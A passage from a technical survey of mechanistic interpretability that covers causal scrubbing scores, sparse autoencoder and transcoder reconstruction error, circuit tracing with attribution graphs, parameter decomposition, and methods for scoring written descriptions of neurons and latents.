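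A control experiment also shows that a high score can depend very little on the part under study. Under the hypothesis about the counting heads' input, the first-layer head's output is essential. But when Chan and colleagues replaced that output along those paths with the head's output on a random string, the score fell only from 88% to 84%.

### Induction heads in a two-layer model

The other experiment used real text. The model had two layers of eight attention heads each, no feedforward blocks, and had learned from a collection of web pages. Two heads in the second layer looked like induction heads. The researchers measured the loss only after tokens where copying from earlier in the text tends to help. The original loss there was 0.160 nats, and running the two heads on an unrelated text raised it to 0.213. Every score below is a share of this gap of 0.053 nats, so it concerns the contribution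 of two heads rather than the whole model. (Against a uniform guess over 50,000 tokens, even the model with the two heads scrambled would score 99.5%.)

An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at each earlier position, attends where the two match, and copies a value from there. Suppose a text contains "Dursley", which the model splits into " D", "urs" and "ley", and later ends with "Durs". In the standard account of induction, the query at the second "urs" comes from that token alone. The key at "ley" comes from a first-layer head that marks each position with the token before it, so the key encodes "urs" and matches the query. The value is the token "ley", which the model then predicts.

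*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that this account recovered 35% when the researchers applied it to queries, keys and values together. They then revised it step by step.

| Information that reaches the induction heads | Query only | Key only | Value only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds all first-layer heads, with attention unrelated to the text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
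| Adds the last three tokens to queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead, treats three of them as reading only the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Adds a rule for exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The highest score, 91%, came from exempting four heads from the test, which leaves what they do unexplained. The 86% that followed is therefore the better result. Three of those heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. A first-layer head reads only the tokens themselves, so attending to another copy of " Democratic" gives the same output as attending to the current one. The researchers could therefore replace each head's output with what it would have been had the head attended only to the current position, taking the difference between the two outputs from an unrelated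 text. The last row covers cases where the previous-token head skips back further, for instance over the apostrophe in "I've". It uses a short rule to sort positions into typical and atypical ones.

These numbers are consistent with the 10–20% that Shlegeris and Greenblatt later discussed, which was an estimate for replacing induction heads with a few lines of code. In the scrubbing experiments, the two heads still did the matching and copying with their trained weights. The hypothesis only limited what information could reach them, which is a weaker claim and so should score higher.

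### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

The same difference between a loose and a strict claim explains why Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Cody Rushing got two scores, 77% and 30–40%, for the copy-suppression head mentioned earlier. They got 77% by restricting the head to copy suppression, which limits what it can do after it has chosen a word to attend to. They also hypothesized that only certain directions in the query matter to that choice, and they got 30–40% when they removed all the others.

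In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Nanda gave a further reason to trust the 77%. He recalled, without confidence, that the researchers sampled from the 5% of cases where the head helped most, removed those that a program recognised as copy suppression, and read the rest. Most were variants of copy suppression, such as cases where the tokenizer had split a word differently because no space came before it. So what the head does seems fairly clear, and much of the missing 23% may be copy suppression that the program didn't recognise. This evidence doesn't show how the head selects the word to suppress, which a person would also need to know to predict its behaviour on new text.

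### How false hypotheses pass

If a hypothesis fails the test by a wide margin, it is wrong or incomplete, because the swaps would not have changed the average loss if it were true. Passing is weaker evidence, since the average loss can also stay the same when the hypothesis is false.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on small artificial programs whose workings were known. In one test, a program added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers scrubbed it under all 24 hypotheses about the order. The method did well, since correct hypotheses gave a loss of zero and the loss grew with the number of steps the hypothesis got wrong.

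The test failed on a program with a systematic error. The program adds up a list whose last entry is always +1 or −1, then mistakenly adds 2, so its answer is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores the last entry, so the test replaces that entry with one from another list. Half the time the new entry is the same, and the answer is still 2 too high. A quarter of the time −1 replaces +1, which lowers the answer by 2 and makes it correct. In the remaining quarter +1 replaces −1, and the answer is 4 too high. The average error is still 2, compared with 6 for shuffled answers, so the false hypothesis scores 100%.

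The researchers advise looking at the loss on each input, which would expose this kind of cancellation. The choice of loss also matters, because with squared error the same swaps would have raised the average from 4 to 6. Cancellation can happen only if the model makes errors, since otherwise a swap could not improve any of its answers. It is therefore a minor concern for the bracket checker but a larger one for language models, whose loss on ordinary text is never close to zero.

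Chan and colleagues constructed other cases themselves. In one, an induction head adds 10 to the score of the right token, an inhibiting head subtracts 3, and a third mechanism adds 3. The last two cancel, so a hypothesis that mentions only the induction head accounts for the full total while missing both of them. Chan and colleagues expect such exact cancellation to be rare.

A false hypothesis can even raise the model's reward, by adding information that the model lacks. Suppose the task is to guess one bit of a number's hash, a scrambled code that the model can't compute. In easy rounds a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model guesses. In hard rounds a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so the model declines to answer and gets 0. The false hypothesis is that the model gives its guess in easy rounds and the correct answer in hard ones. Under this hypothesis,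 a hard round whose answer is 1 can take its activations from any easy round where the model guessed 1. Half the swaps for hard rounds are of this kind, and each turns a refusal into a correct answer. The average reward over all rounds rises from 0.25 to about 2.6.

In a milder case, a hypothesis about the bracket checker's nesting head scored 77%. Chan and colleagues made the hypothesis more specific by dividing the head's input into several terms, which the procedure then drew from different strings. The score rose to 84%, although a more specific hypothesis should be harder to satisfy. It rose because some strings contain incidental evidence of imbalance that the hypothesis overlooks, and mixing terms from several strings diluted that evidence. Chan and colleagues rejected the improvement as unjustified.

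Vague hypotheses can also pass. "This part sorts a list" is true whichever sorting algorithm the network uses, so scrubbing can't show which one it uses. The test also covers only the inputs in the dataset, and two mechanisms that give the same results on those inputs may differ on others. The hypothesis that everything matters permits no swaps that could change the loss, so it scores 100% on every network. *Causal scrubbing* acknowledges that a lookup table of the network's outputs would pass too, since the method checks only whether an interpretation is faithful, not whether it is enlightening.

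A score therefore needs a measure of the hypothesis's specificity beside it, but there is no agreed measure. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how much a hypothesis may restrict the random draws. To catch false hypotheses, they propose letting an opponent add details to the hypothesis. If an added detail changes the predicted loss by much, the original hypothesis left out something important. This would catch the counterexamples above, but they don't know how to handle an opponent who wants to divide the network in a way that is incompatible with the original division.

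### The faithfulness of a circuit

Most published circuits are reported with a simpler score called faithfulness, the share of the behaviour that remains when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. The best-known example is the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". The logit difference measures this preference as the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", before the model converts scores into probabilities. The circuit kept 87% of this difference under mean ablation of everything else.

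Variengien, who helped to find the circuit, later tested it with causal scrubbing. He ran everything outside the circuit on sentences of the same form with different names, but left all the feedforward blocks unrestricted because the original work had not tried to explain them. The circuit kept 50% of the logit difference. When he also restricted the routes through the feedforward blocks and allowed only direct connections between the circuit's heads, it kept 22%. The results varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. Over 100 sentences, the standard error of each average is about 6 points, which is too small to explain the drop from 87%.

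Variengien gives two reasons for the difference between the scrubbing result and the faithfulness score. First, replacing activations with ones from other sentences did more damage than replacing them with averages, which fits the earlier comparison of ablation methods in OPT and Mistral. Second, scrubbing tests paths, while the faithfulness score tests whole components, so a head in the circuit stays intact for every later head that uses it, even along connections that the circuit diagram leaves out. Because both things changed at once, we can't tell from his numbers how much each contributed. He concluded that the circuit was probably one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many more paths matter. He became less confident in the explanation, though not enough to seriously doubt the paper.

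The choice of ablation method can also raise the score. In *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) replace an ablated component with the constant that minimizes the loss, and search for small circuits that do well under this treatment. The loss can't be higher than with random resampling of the same components, because resampling averages the loss over many possible substitutes and the best constant does at least as well as that average. This is a reasonable approach, since a low score should reflect missing information rather than a disruptive substitute. But the same circuit can get different scores under the two methods, so a faithfulness score of 87% means little without the ablation method used to measure it.

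*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers ablate an attention layer in a language model, a later layer appears to take over its function. So the other test of a circuit, whether the behaviour fails without it, can mislead in real language models much as it did in the dropout example above.

### Circuits without labels

A circuit could score 99% on every one of these tests and still lack the descriptions that would make it an explanation. In the induction experiments, the interpretation graph was the network with some connections removed, and its nodes had no features attached. Variengien's 50% also includes the contribution of feedforward blocks that nobody had described. In both cases, the trained weights do the computing, and the hypothesis only determines which inputs they receive.

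Even when a hypothesis names features, causal scrubbing uses the names only to sort inputs into groups. In the example with three numbers, relabeling A as representing whether the first number is *at most* 3 would not change the groups, so every swap and the score would also stay the same. The test requires the hypothesis to specify which inputs should have interchangeable activations, but not what A's activation will be on a given input.

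The bracket checker has one component for which Chan and colleagues did more. The first-layer head spreads its attention roughly evenly from the current position to the end of the string. For each opening bracket it adds a vector $h_{\text{open}}$, and for each closing bracket a nearly opposite vector $h_{\text{close}}$. If $p$ is the share of opening brackets, its output should be close to

$$\phi(p) = (2p - 1)\,\frac{h_{\text{open}} - h_{\text{close}}}{2}$$

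They split the head's real output into $\phi(p)$ and a remainder, then replaced the remainder with one from a random string. The loss was 0.53, compared with 0.55 without the split, so the remainder hardly mattered. Here a person can count the brackets, calculate the activation by hand, and substitute it for the real one.

This was possible because the head's output depends on a single number that anyone can count. Descriptions of neurons and latents in language models are sentences like "active on French text", which don't specify how active the unit should be on each token, so someone has to decide. The first difficulty is finding units that a sentence describes even roughly correctly.

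## What is lost when activations are rebuilt from sparse latents

Sparse autoencoders are the usual source of units to explain. Their latents tend to be easier to describe than neurons, but they rebuild an activation only approximately. Replacing the original activation with the rebuilt one therefore lowers the model's performance somewhat, even before any latent is explained.

### Autoencoders and transcoders

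An autoencoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer vector $z$, whose entries are the latents, and then turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, start from the version that Bricken and colleagues used:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

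ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a fixed direction, and the reconstruction adds up the columns of the active latents, each multiplied by how active its latent is. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error and the right-hand term is a penalty on the total activity of the latents. Raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active and makes the error larger.

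The penalty has a side effect, which is that it also shrinks the latents that should be active. Gao and colleagues removed it and imposed sparsity directly with a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

With $k = 2$, for example, a TopK autoencoder changes the values 0.2, 3.1, 0.9 and 1.4 to 0, 3.1, 0 and 1.4. Training then only has to minimize the reconstruction error. With the same number of active latents, TopK autoencoders had a lower error than ReLU ones, and the gap grew with the size of the dictionary.

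A transcoder has the same architecture but a different target. As *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) defines it, a transcoder takes the input of a component, such as a feedforward block, and predicts the component's output. So an autoencoder's latents describe what an activation contains, while a transcoder's latents stand in for the computation between two activations. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) adds a skip connection, the matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ below:

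$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

The skip connection handles the linear part of the block's computation, and it improved the approximation without lowering the latents' interpretability scores. But $W_{\text{skip}}$ acts on every token and has no latents, so descriptions of the latents omit it. Paulo and Belrose used this design, with $k = 32$, for their experiment on Pythia 160M.

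*Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* found transcoders at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as autoencoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared them on a model whose feedforward output is always the sum of a few known vectors, one per active neuron. The transcoder's final error was 3.8 times lower than the autoencoder's, and its vectors were closer to the known ones. That model's feedforward blocks already have the form of a transcoder, so the advantage may be smaller in an ordinary model.

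### Sparsity against accuracy

A reconstruction error is hard to interpret without knowing the number of latents in the dictionary, $n$, and the number active at once, $k$. Reconstruction becomes trivial when $k$ approaches the length of the activation vector. Gao and colleagues also describe the opposite extreme, an infinitely large dictionary with $k = 1$, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own latent but would reveal no structure.

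Between these extremes, they fitted a formula to the errors of autoencoders trained on GPT-4:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\,\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\,\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

Always guessing the average activation gives an error of 1. The left-hand term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the right-hand term does not depend on $n$. With their fitted constants and 128 active latents, the right-hand term is 0.18, so even an unlimited dictionary would leave 18% of the error from guessing the average. The full formula gives 23% for 16 million latents and 19% for 16 billion, although 16 billion is far more latents than any dictionary they trained had.

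Some of the shortfall comes from latents that stop activating during training and so contribute nothing. Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents could stop activating. In their largest autoencoder, changes to the initial weights and the training loss kept the share to 7%.

### The loss before any words

To measure how much the reconstruction degrades the model's predictions, researchers run the model up to the chosen layer, replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$, run the remaining layers as usual, and record the next-token loss. With a transcoder, they replace the output of the feedforward block instead. This test doesn't require descriptions of the latents, because the trained encoder computes their values from the model's own activations.

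The best-known result, now mainly of historical interest, is from 2024, when Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. It reconstructed the residual stream at a single point, five sixths of the way through the network. Replacing the original activations with the reconstruction raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same replacement avoided 98.2% of the increase in loss caused by zeroing the residual stream. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same error with the same number active per token ($k$), so an autoencoder of this size would probably do worse on a bigger model.

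Perfect descriptions of the latents would let someone predict every latent's activation exactly, but multiplying those activations by $W_{\text{dec}}$ would only give $\hat{x}$ again, with the same loss as before. So even perfect descriptions of all 16 million latents would not, except by luck, recover more than the equivalent of 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

A researcher can remove this limit by adding the reconstruction error, the vector $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$, back to the reconstruction. This restores the original activation, so the model performs exactly as it did originally. But computing $\varepsilon$ requires the original activation at every token, and nobody has described what $\varepsilon$ contains. If an experiment keeps $\varepsilon$ while replacing the latents with predictions from descriptions, the score includes whatever $\varepsilon$ contributes.

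The size of the reconstruction error doesn't determine how much the loss rises. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes Wes Gurnee's finding that autoencoder reconstructions raise the loss more than random changes of the same size. It also cites two later studies, which found that this gap disappears if the random change points along the difference between two real activations. This suggests that the errors are harmful because they lie in directions the model uses, while most random directions have little effect on it.

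### The error that larger dictionaries leave

Engels and colleagues borrow the term "dark matter" for the part of an activation that the autoencoder fails to explain. They studied it in publicly available autoencoders for three models: Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. For each autoencoder, they looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error vector from the original activation, which splits the error into two parts:

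$$\varepsilon = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(\varepsilon - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

$B$ predicted about half of the variation in the error vector, with a range from 15% to 72% depending on the autoencoder. It would have predicted none if the errors were random noise. One reason to expect some linear error is that dictionaries are incomplete. If the model represents a concept as a direction and the dictionary has no latent for it, the error will contain that direction, and a matrix can extract it from $x$. Another possible reason is that the autoencoder makes every latent slightly too small, but Engels and colleagues found that this accounted for only part of the effect.

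As the dictionary grows with the number of active latents held fixed, the linear error shrinks, as one would expect if larger dictionaries include concepts that smaller ones lack. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant while dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude in the middle layers that the researchers studied most closely (layer 12 of the smaller Gemma model and layer 20 of the larger one). It fell somewhat in other layers, though fewer autoencoders were available there. If the nonlinear error does stay constant, it would explain at least part of the floor in Gao and colleagues' formula.

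To test whether the nonlinear error also consists of missing concepts, Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error, linear and nonlinear. They used a dictionary of 16,000 latents for the larger Gemma model, where the two parts were about equal in size. The autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on interpretability. These differences support the idea that the two parts differ in kind, but they are too small to settle it.

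The nonlinear error matters for prediction. Adding either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction improved the loss roughly in proportion to the part's size. A slower encoder that searches for the best combination of latents for each activation cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Reconstructions of the preceding components' outputs predicted 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error, which traces some of it to earlier latents but leaves most of it unexplained.

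The linear half doesn't count as understood either, because the matrix $B$ is a table of millions of numbers and, like the skip connection, has no description. Engels and colleagues suggest building a small linear channel like this into future autoencoders, which would improve the loss but leave more of the computation outside the latents. They also found that larger autoencoders mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, so the error isn't spread evenly over the text.

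### Replacing every layer at once

Everything so far concerns one layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction from replacement. Reconstruction is how well a transcoder approximates one block's output, and replacement is how well a model with transcoders throughout approximates the original model. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good replacement, because errors in early layers change the input to later ones.

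Suppose transcoders $T_\ell$ replace the feedforward blocks $f_\ell$ in every layer. Let $h_\ell$ be the residual stream in the original model, and let $\delta_\ell$ be the error that has built up before layer $\ell$. Leaving attention aside, the error after the layer is

$$\delta_{\ell+1} = \delta_\ell + \big[T_\ell(h_\ell) - f_\ell(h_\ell)\big] + \big[T_\ell(h_\ell + \delta_\ell) - T_\ell(h_\ell)\big]$$

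The middle bracket is the ordinary reconstruction error, which training keeps small. The right bracket is the transcoder's response to errors from earlier layers. Training doesn't limit this response, because researchers usually train each transcoder on activations from the unmodified model, where $\delta_\ell$ is zero. A small shift in the input can also change which latents are among the top $k$. In a full transformer, the attention heads compute their attention patterns from the same altered residual stream, which can introduce further errors.

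The largest published attempt to deal with this is a pair of 2025 papers from Anthropic. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use cross-layer transcoders, whose latents take their input from the residual stream at one layer but contribute to the outputs of the feedforward blocks at that layer and every later one. The reconstruction of the block at layer $\ell$ therefore adds up contributions from all the layers so far:

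$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^\ell$ holds the latents at layer $\ell$, and JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a threshold fixed in training. The design shortens chains. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven latents in a row that all stood for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the whole chain with latents in layer 1. (*CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for training transcoders of this kind.)

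Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a more capable production model from Anthropic. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million latents, of which 88 were active per token on average, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku they used 30 million latents, with 235 active per token, and the error was 21.7%, nearly twice as high even with three times as many latents.

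They then built a replacement model that uses the reconstructions in place of every feedforward block's output and keeps the original attention heads. The replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Replacement models built from ordinary transcoders, or from neurons with weak activations set to zero, matched less often. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still gives about 50% for complete replacement.

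The choice of prompts affects this number. Ameisen and colleagues used only cases where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, to leave out uninteresting tokens. Agreement would probably be higher on the easy tokens they excluded and lower on tokens the original model gets wrong. Like the top-1 agreement in Nguyen's work on n-gram rules, this measure can't be converted into a share of loss recovered.

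### Adding the errors back

A replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to how the original arrived at a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore study single prompts with what they call a local replacement model. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains the difference: the full replacement model uses the reconstructions alone, while the local one corrects them by the reconstruction error and so preserves the original outputs. The procedure has three steps:

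1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream.
2. Run the replacement model with these recorded values held fixed.
3. At every layer and token, add the difference between the real feedforward output and its reconstruction, as a constant.

The result has exactly the same activations and output as the original model on that prompt. This is true however bad the transcoder is, because a worse transcoder only makes the constants larger. Finding the constants for a new prompt requires running the original model again.

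With the attention patterns fixed, each latent's input is a weighted sum of contributions from earlier latents, the prompt tokens and the constants. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as an attribution graph. The constants appear as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no inputs, so an influence can't be traced back past them.

Two scores computed from the graph measure how much of the computation depends on the errors. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from tokens and latents instead of error nodes. The replacement score, which is stricter, is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", where the next word is "telephone", the graph from the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of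 0.61. Ordinary transcoders scored almost as high on completeness, at 0.78, but only 0.37 on replacement.

Path length can explain most of this difference. If errors supply a fifth of the input at every step, about $0.8^{2.3} = 0.60$ of the influence survives 2.3 steps, the average path length for the cross-layer transcoder on another of their prompts. Ordinary transcoders averaged 3.7 steps on that prompt, so if errors supply 22% of their input at every step, about $0.78^{3.7} = 0.40$ survives. These estimates are rough because they combine figures from two prompts, but they show how a moderate error per step becomes a large one over several steps.

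The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for "capital" to promote "Austin". To check this in the original model, the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents found with a prompt about Oakland. The answer changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state, as the graph predicted.

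Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A quarter is the researchers' own impression, and it doesn't mean that the method recovers 25% of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues describe two kinds of failure:

- **Errors.** Asked to write malware in a request with scrambled spelling and capital letters, the model refused. Nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.
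- **Attention.** Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model says "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. It doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the part that induction heads explain. Because the method takes the attention patterns as given, it would miss this even with no reconstruction error.

Adding the errors back also doesn't ensure that the local replacement model works the way the original does. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change to the activations in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The discrepancies grew with each further layer, especially in the size of the effects, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse. A latent's influence in the graph still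 predicted fairly well how much ablating it affected later latents, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

Some of the disagreement may come from the cross-layer design. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* trained such transcoders on a toy model that computes logical functions in several known steps. The transcoder could produce the right outputs by summing one-step circuits, and common sparsity penalties favored this solution. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in the Copenhagen example, where ordinary transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer version hides this. The design that gives better replacement scores may therefore also misrepresent the order of the steps.

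### Later replacement models and decomposed weights

Some later replacement models agree with the original model much more often, but on narrower text. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter language model chose the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time. The test used 50 prompts for each stage of a memory task, where the next token may be far easier to predict than in the prompts Ameisen and colleagues selected. Any replacement model that keeps its error terms would also have high agreement by construction. The result therefore doesn't show that agreement under complete replacement has risen from 50% to nearly 99% on ordinary text.

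A different approach is to decompose the model's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, developed a version for toy models whose mechanisms were known. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then extended it to a complete language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices plus a small remainder:

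$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each term in the sum is a subcomponent, which measures how far the incoming activation points in the direction $V_c$ and adds that amount of $U_c$ to the output. A separate network estimates how important each subcomponent is on each token, from 0 to 1. If the estimate is 0, ablating the subcomponent partly or completely, in any combination with other unimportant ones, should not change the model's predictions. The combinations matter because two subcomponents may cancel out, in which case removing both does no harm but removing only one does. Training therefore tests both random combinations and ones optimized to do the most damage.

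Unlike circuit tracing, the method covers attention as well as feedforward blocks. In one attention layer, for example, Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of subcomponents that together detect "it" followed by a linking verb such as "is". The decomposition uses about 10,000 subcomponents for the model's 24 matrices, excluding those that convert tokens to vectors and back. Processing a token requires 205 of these subcomponents on average.

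Bushnaq and colleagues used the checkpoint method described earlier to calculate the compute-equivalent fractions below. They ran the decomposed model without the remainder $\Delta$ and found the point in training when the original model had the same loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss (nats) | Compute-equivalent fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, on every token | 2.72 | 82% |
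| Less important ones reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 82% is weak evidence of explanation, because it is measured using every subcomponent on every token and shows only that they add up to nearly the original weights. Random reduction is also a lenient test, because on average it leaves half of each supposedly unneeded subcomponent in place. The 12% measures a sparse explanation, which uses only about 205 subcomponents on a typical token.

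Bushnaq and colleagues compare their results favourably with the 10% for GPT-4. Their results cover the whole model, while the GPT-4 figure came from replacing the activations at a single layer. This is an advance in scope, but their model is far smaller than GPT-4, and the same rise in loss is equivalent to losing a larger share of training compute in a stronger model. They also point out that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute with similar efficiency. Their fractions are probably also somewhat higher because they measured against mid-training checkpoints, whose losses are relatively high.

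They also compared parameter decomposition with ordinary and cross-layer transcoders on the same small model, replacing all four feedforward blocks at once. At equal sparsity, parameter decomposition raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder, under three ways of counting sparsity. But they had trained the transcoders to match each layer's output and their own method to match the model's final predictions, which they concede is arguably unfair. When they trained the methods for the same objectives, that advantage was no longer consistent, although the transcoders did worse than parameter decomposition when the test differed from the training objective.

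The decomposition also fails its strictest test. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimizer to search for the most damaging way to ablate supposedly unimportant subcomponents. They measured how far the predictions moved from the original ones by KL divergence, which is 0 when the two agree. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. They argue that complete resistance to such attacks would not necessarily be desirable, but they describe the decomposition as clearly not robust at that level. Some subcomponents that the importance network marks as irrelevant can therefore still change the output drastically when ablated in certain combinations.

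Even the 12% depends on that network, which chooses the subcomponents for each token. To replace the network with descriptions, someone would have to write down when each subcomponent matters and then predict from the text alone which roughly 205 to use.

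## Scoring written descriptions of single latents and neurons

Researchers usually test written descriptions one unit at a time, without running the model on them. They give a person or a language model a description and some text, ask where in the text the unit should be active, and compare the answers with the unit's recorded activations. Each unit needs only a small set of passages, so researchers can score hundreds of thousands of descriptions.

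### From passages to a sentence

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the standard procedure at OpenAI, where they had GPT-4 write and score descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted it to sparse latents:

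1. Run the language model and its autoencoder on 10 million tokens of web text, and record where each latent is active.
2. Pick 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the latent is active, and mark the active tokens.
3. Ask a language model (here Llama 3.1 70B) for a short description of the pattern.
4. Give the description to a language model that hasn't seen the activations, and test whether it can tell where the latent is active in other passages.

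The choice of passages in step 2 affects the description. One latent in Gemma 2 9B is most active on "buffer". Llama described it as the concept of a buffer when shown only the passages with the strongest activations. When shown passages from across the whole range of activations, Llama wrote a description that also covered "buff" and "Buffy", and accuracy on two tests explained below rose from 80% and 74% to 95% and 93%. For another latent, the strongest passages produced the better description, which was about food and scored 89% on both tests. The full range produced a vague sentence about words near prepositions and articles that scored 57% and 54%, little better than guessing.

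### Three scores for one unit

Suppose a unit is active on the names of working days, and its description is "names of days of the week". The table shows how three tests would apply this description to four short passages, assuming each word is one token and the language model doing the test follows the description literally.

| Passage | True activation | Simulated activation | Detection answer | Word marked for fuzzing | Fuzzing answer |
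|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop opens on Monday | 8 on "Monday" | 10 on "Monday" | Active (right) | Monday | Fits (right) |
| Send it by Friday please | 4 on "Friday" | 10 on "Friday" | Active (right) | Friday | Fits (right) |
| She left Sunday after lunch | 0 throughout | 10 on "Sunday" | Active (wrong) | lunch | Doesn't fit (right) |
| Rain fell on the hills | 0 throughout | 0 throughout | Inactive (right) | hills | Doesn't fit (right) |

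In simulation, the test Bills and colleagues used, a simulator predicts an activation $\hat{a}_t$ for every token $t$. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations $a_t$ over all the passages together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

A perfect score is 1, and unrelated predictions score about 0. The toy description scores 0.75. Correcting it to "Monday to Friday" would raise the score to 0.94, which is still below 1 because the description omits that the unit is twice as active on "Monday" as on "Friday". The square of the correlation is the share of the variance that the predictions account for after the best linear rescaling, so 0.75 corresponds to 56%. Multiplying every prediction by 100 would leave the score unchanged, but a model that ran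 on activations a hundred times too large would break.

Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that need less compute and check only whether a latent is active. In detection, the scorer, a language model, judges whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage. Using the toy description, the scorer judges three of four passages correctly. Its sensitivity (the share of active passages it marks active) is 100%, and its specificity (the share of inactive passages it marks inactive) is 50%.

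Fuzzing marks some tokens in each passage, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. The toy description scores 100% because the marked token in the third passage happened to be "lunch". Marking "Sunday" would have exposed the mistake.

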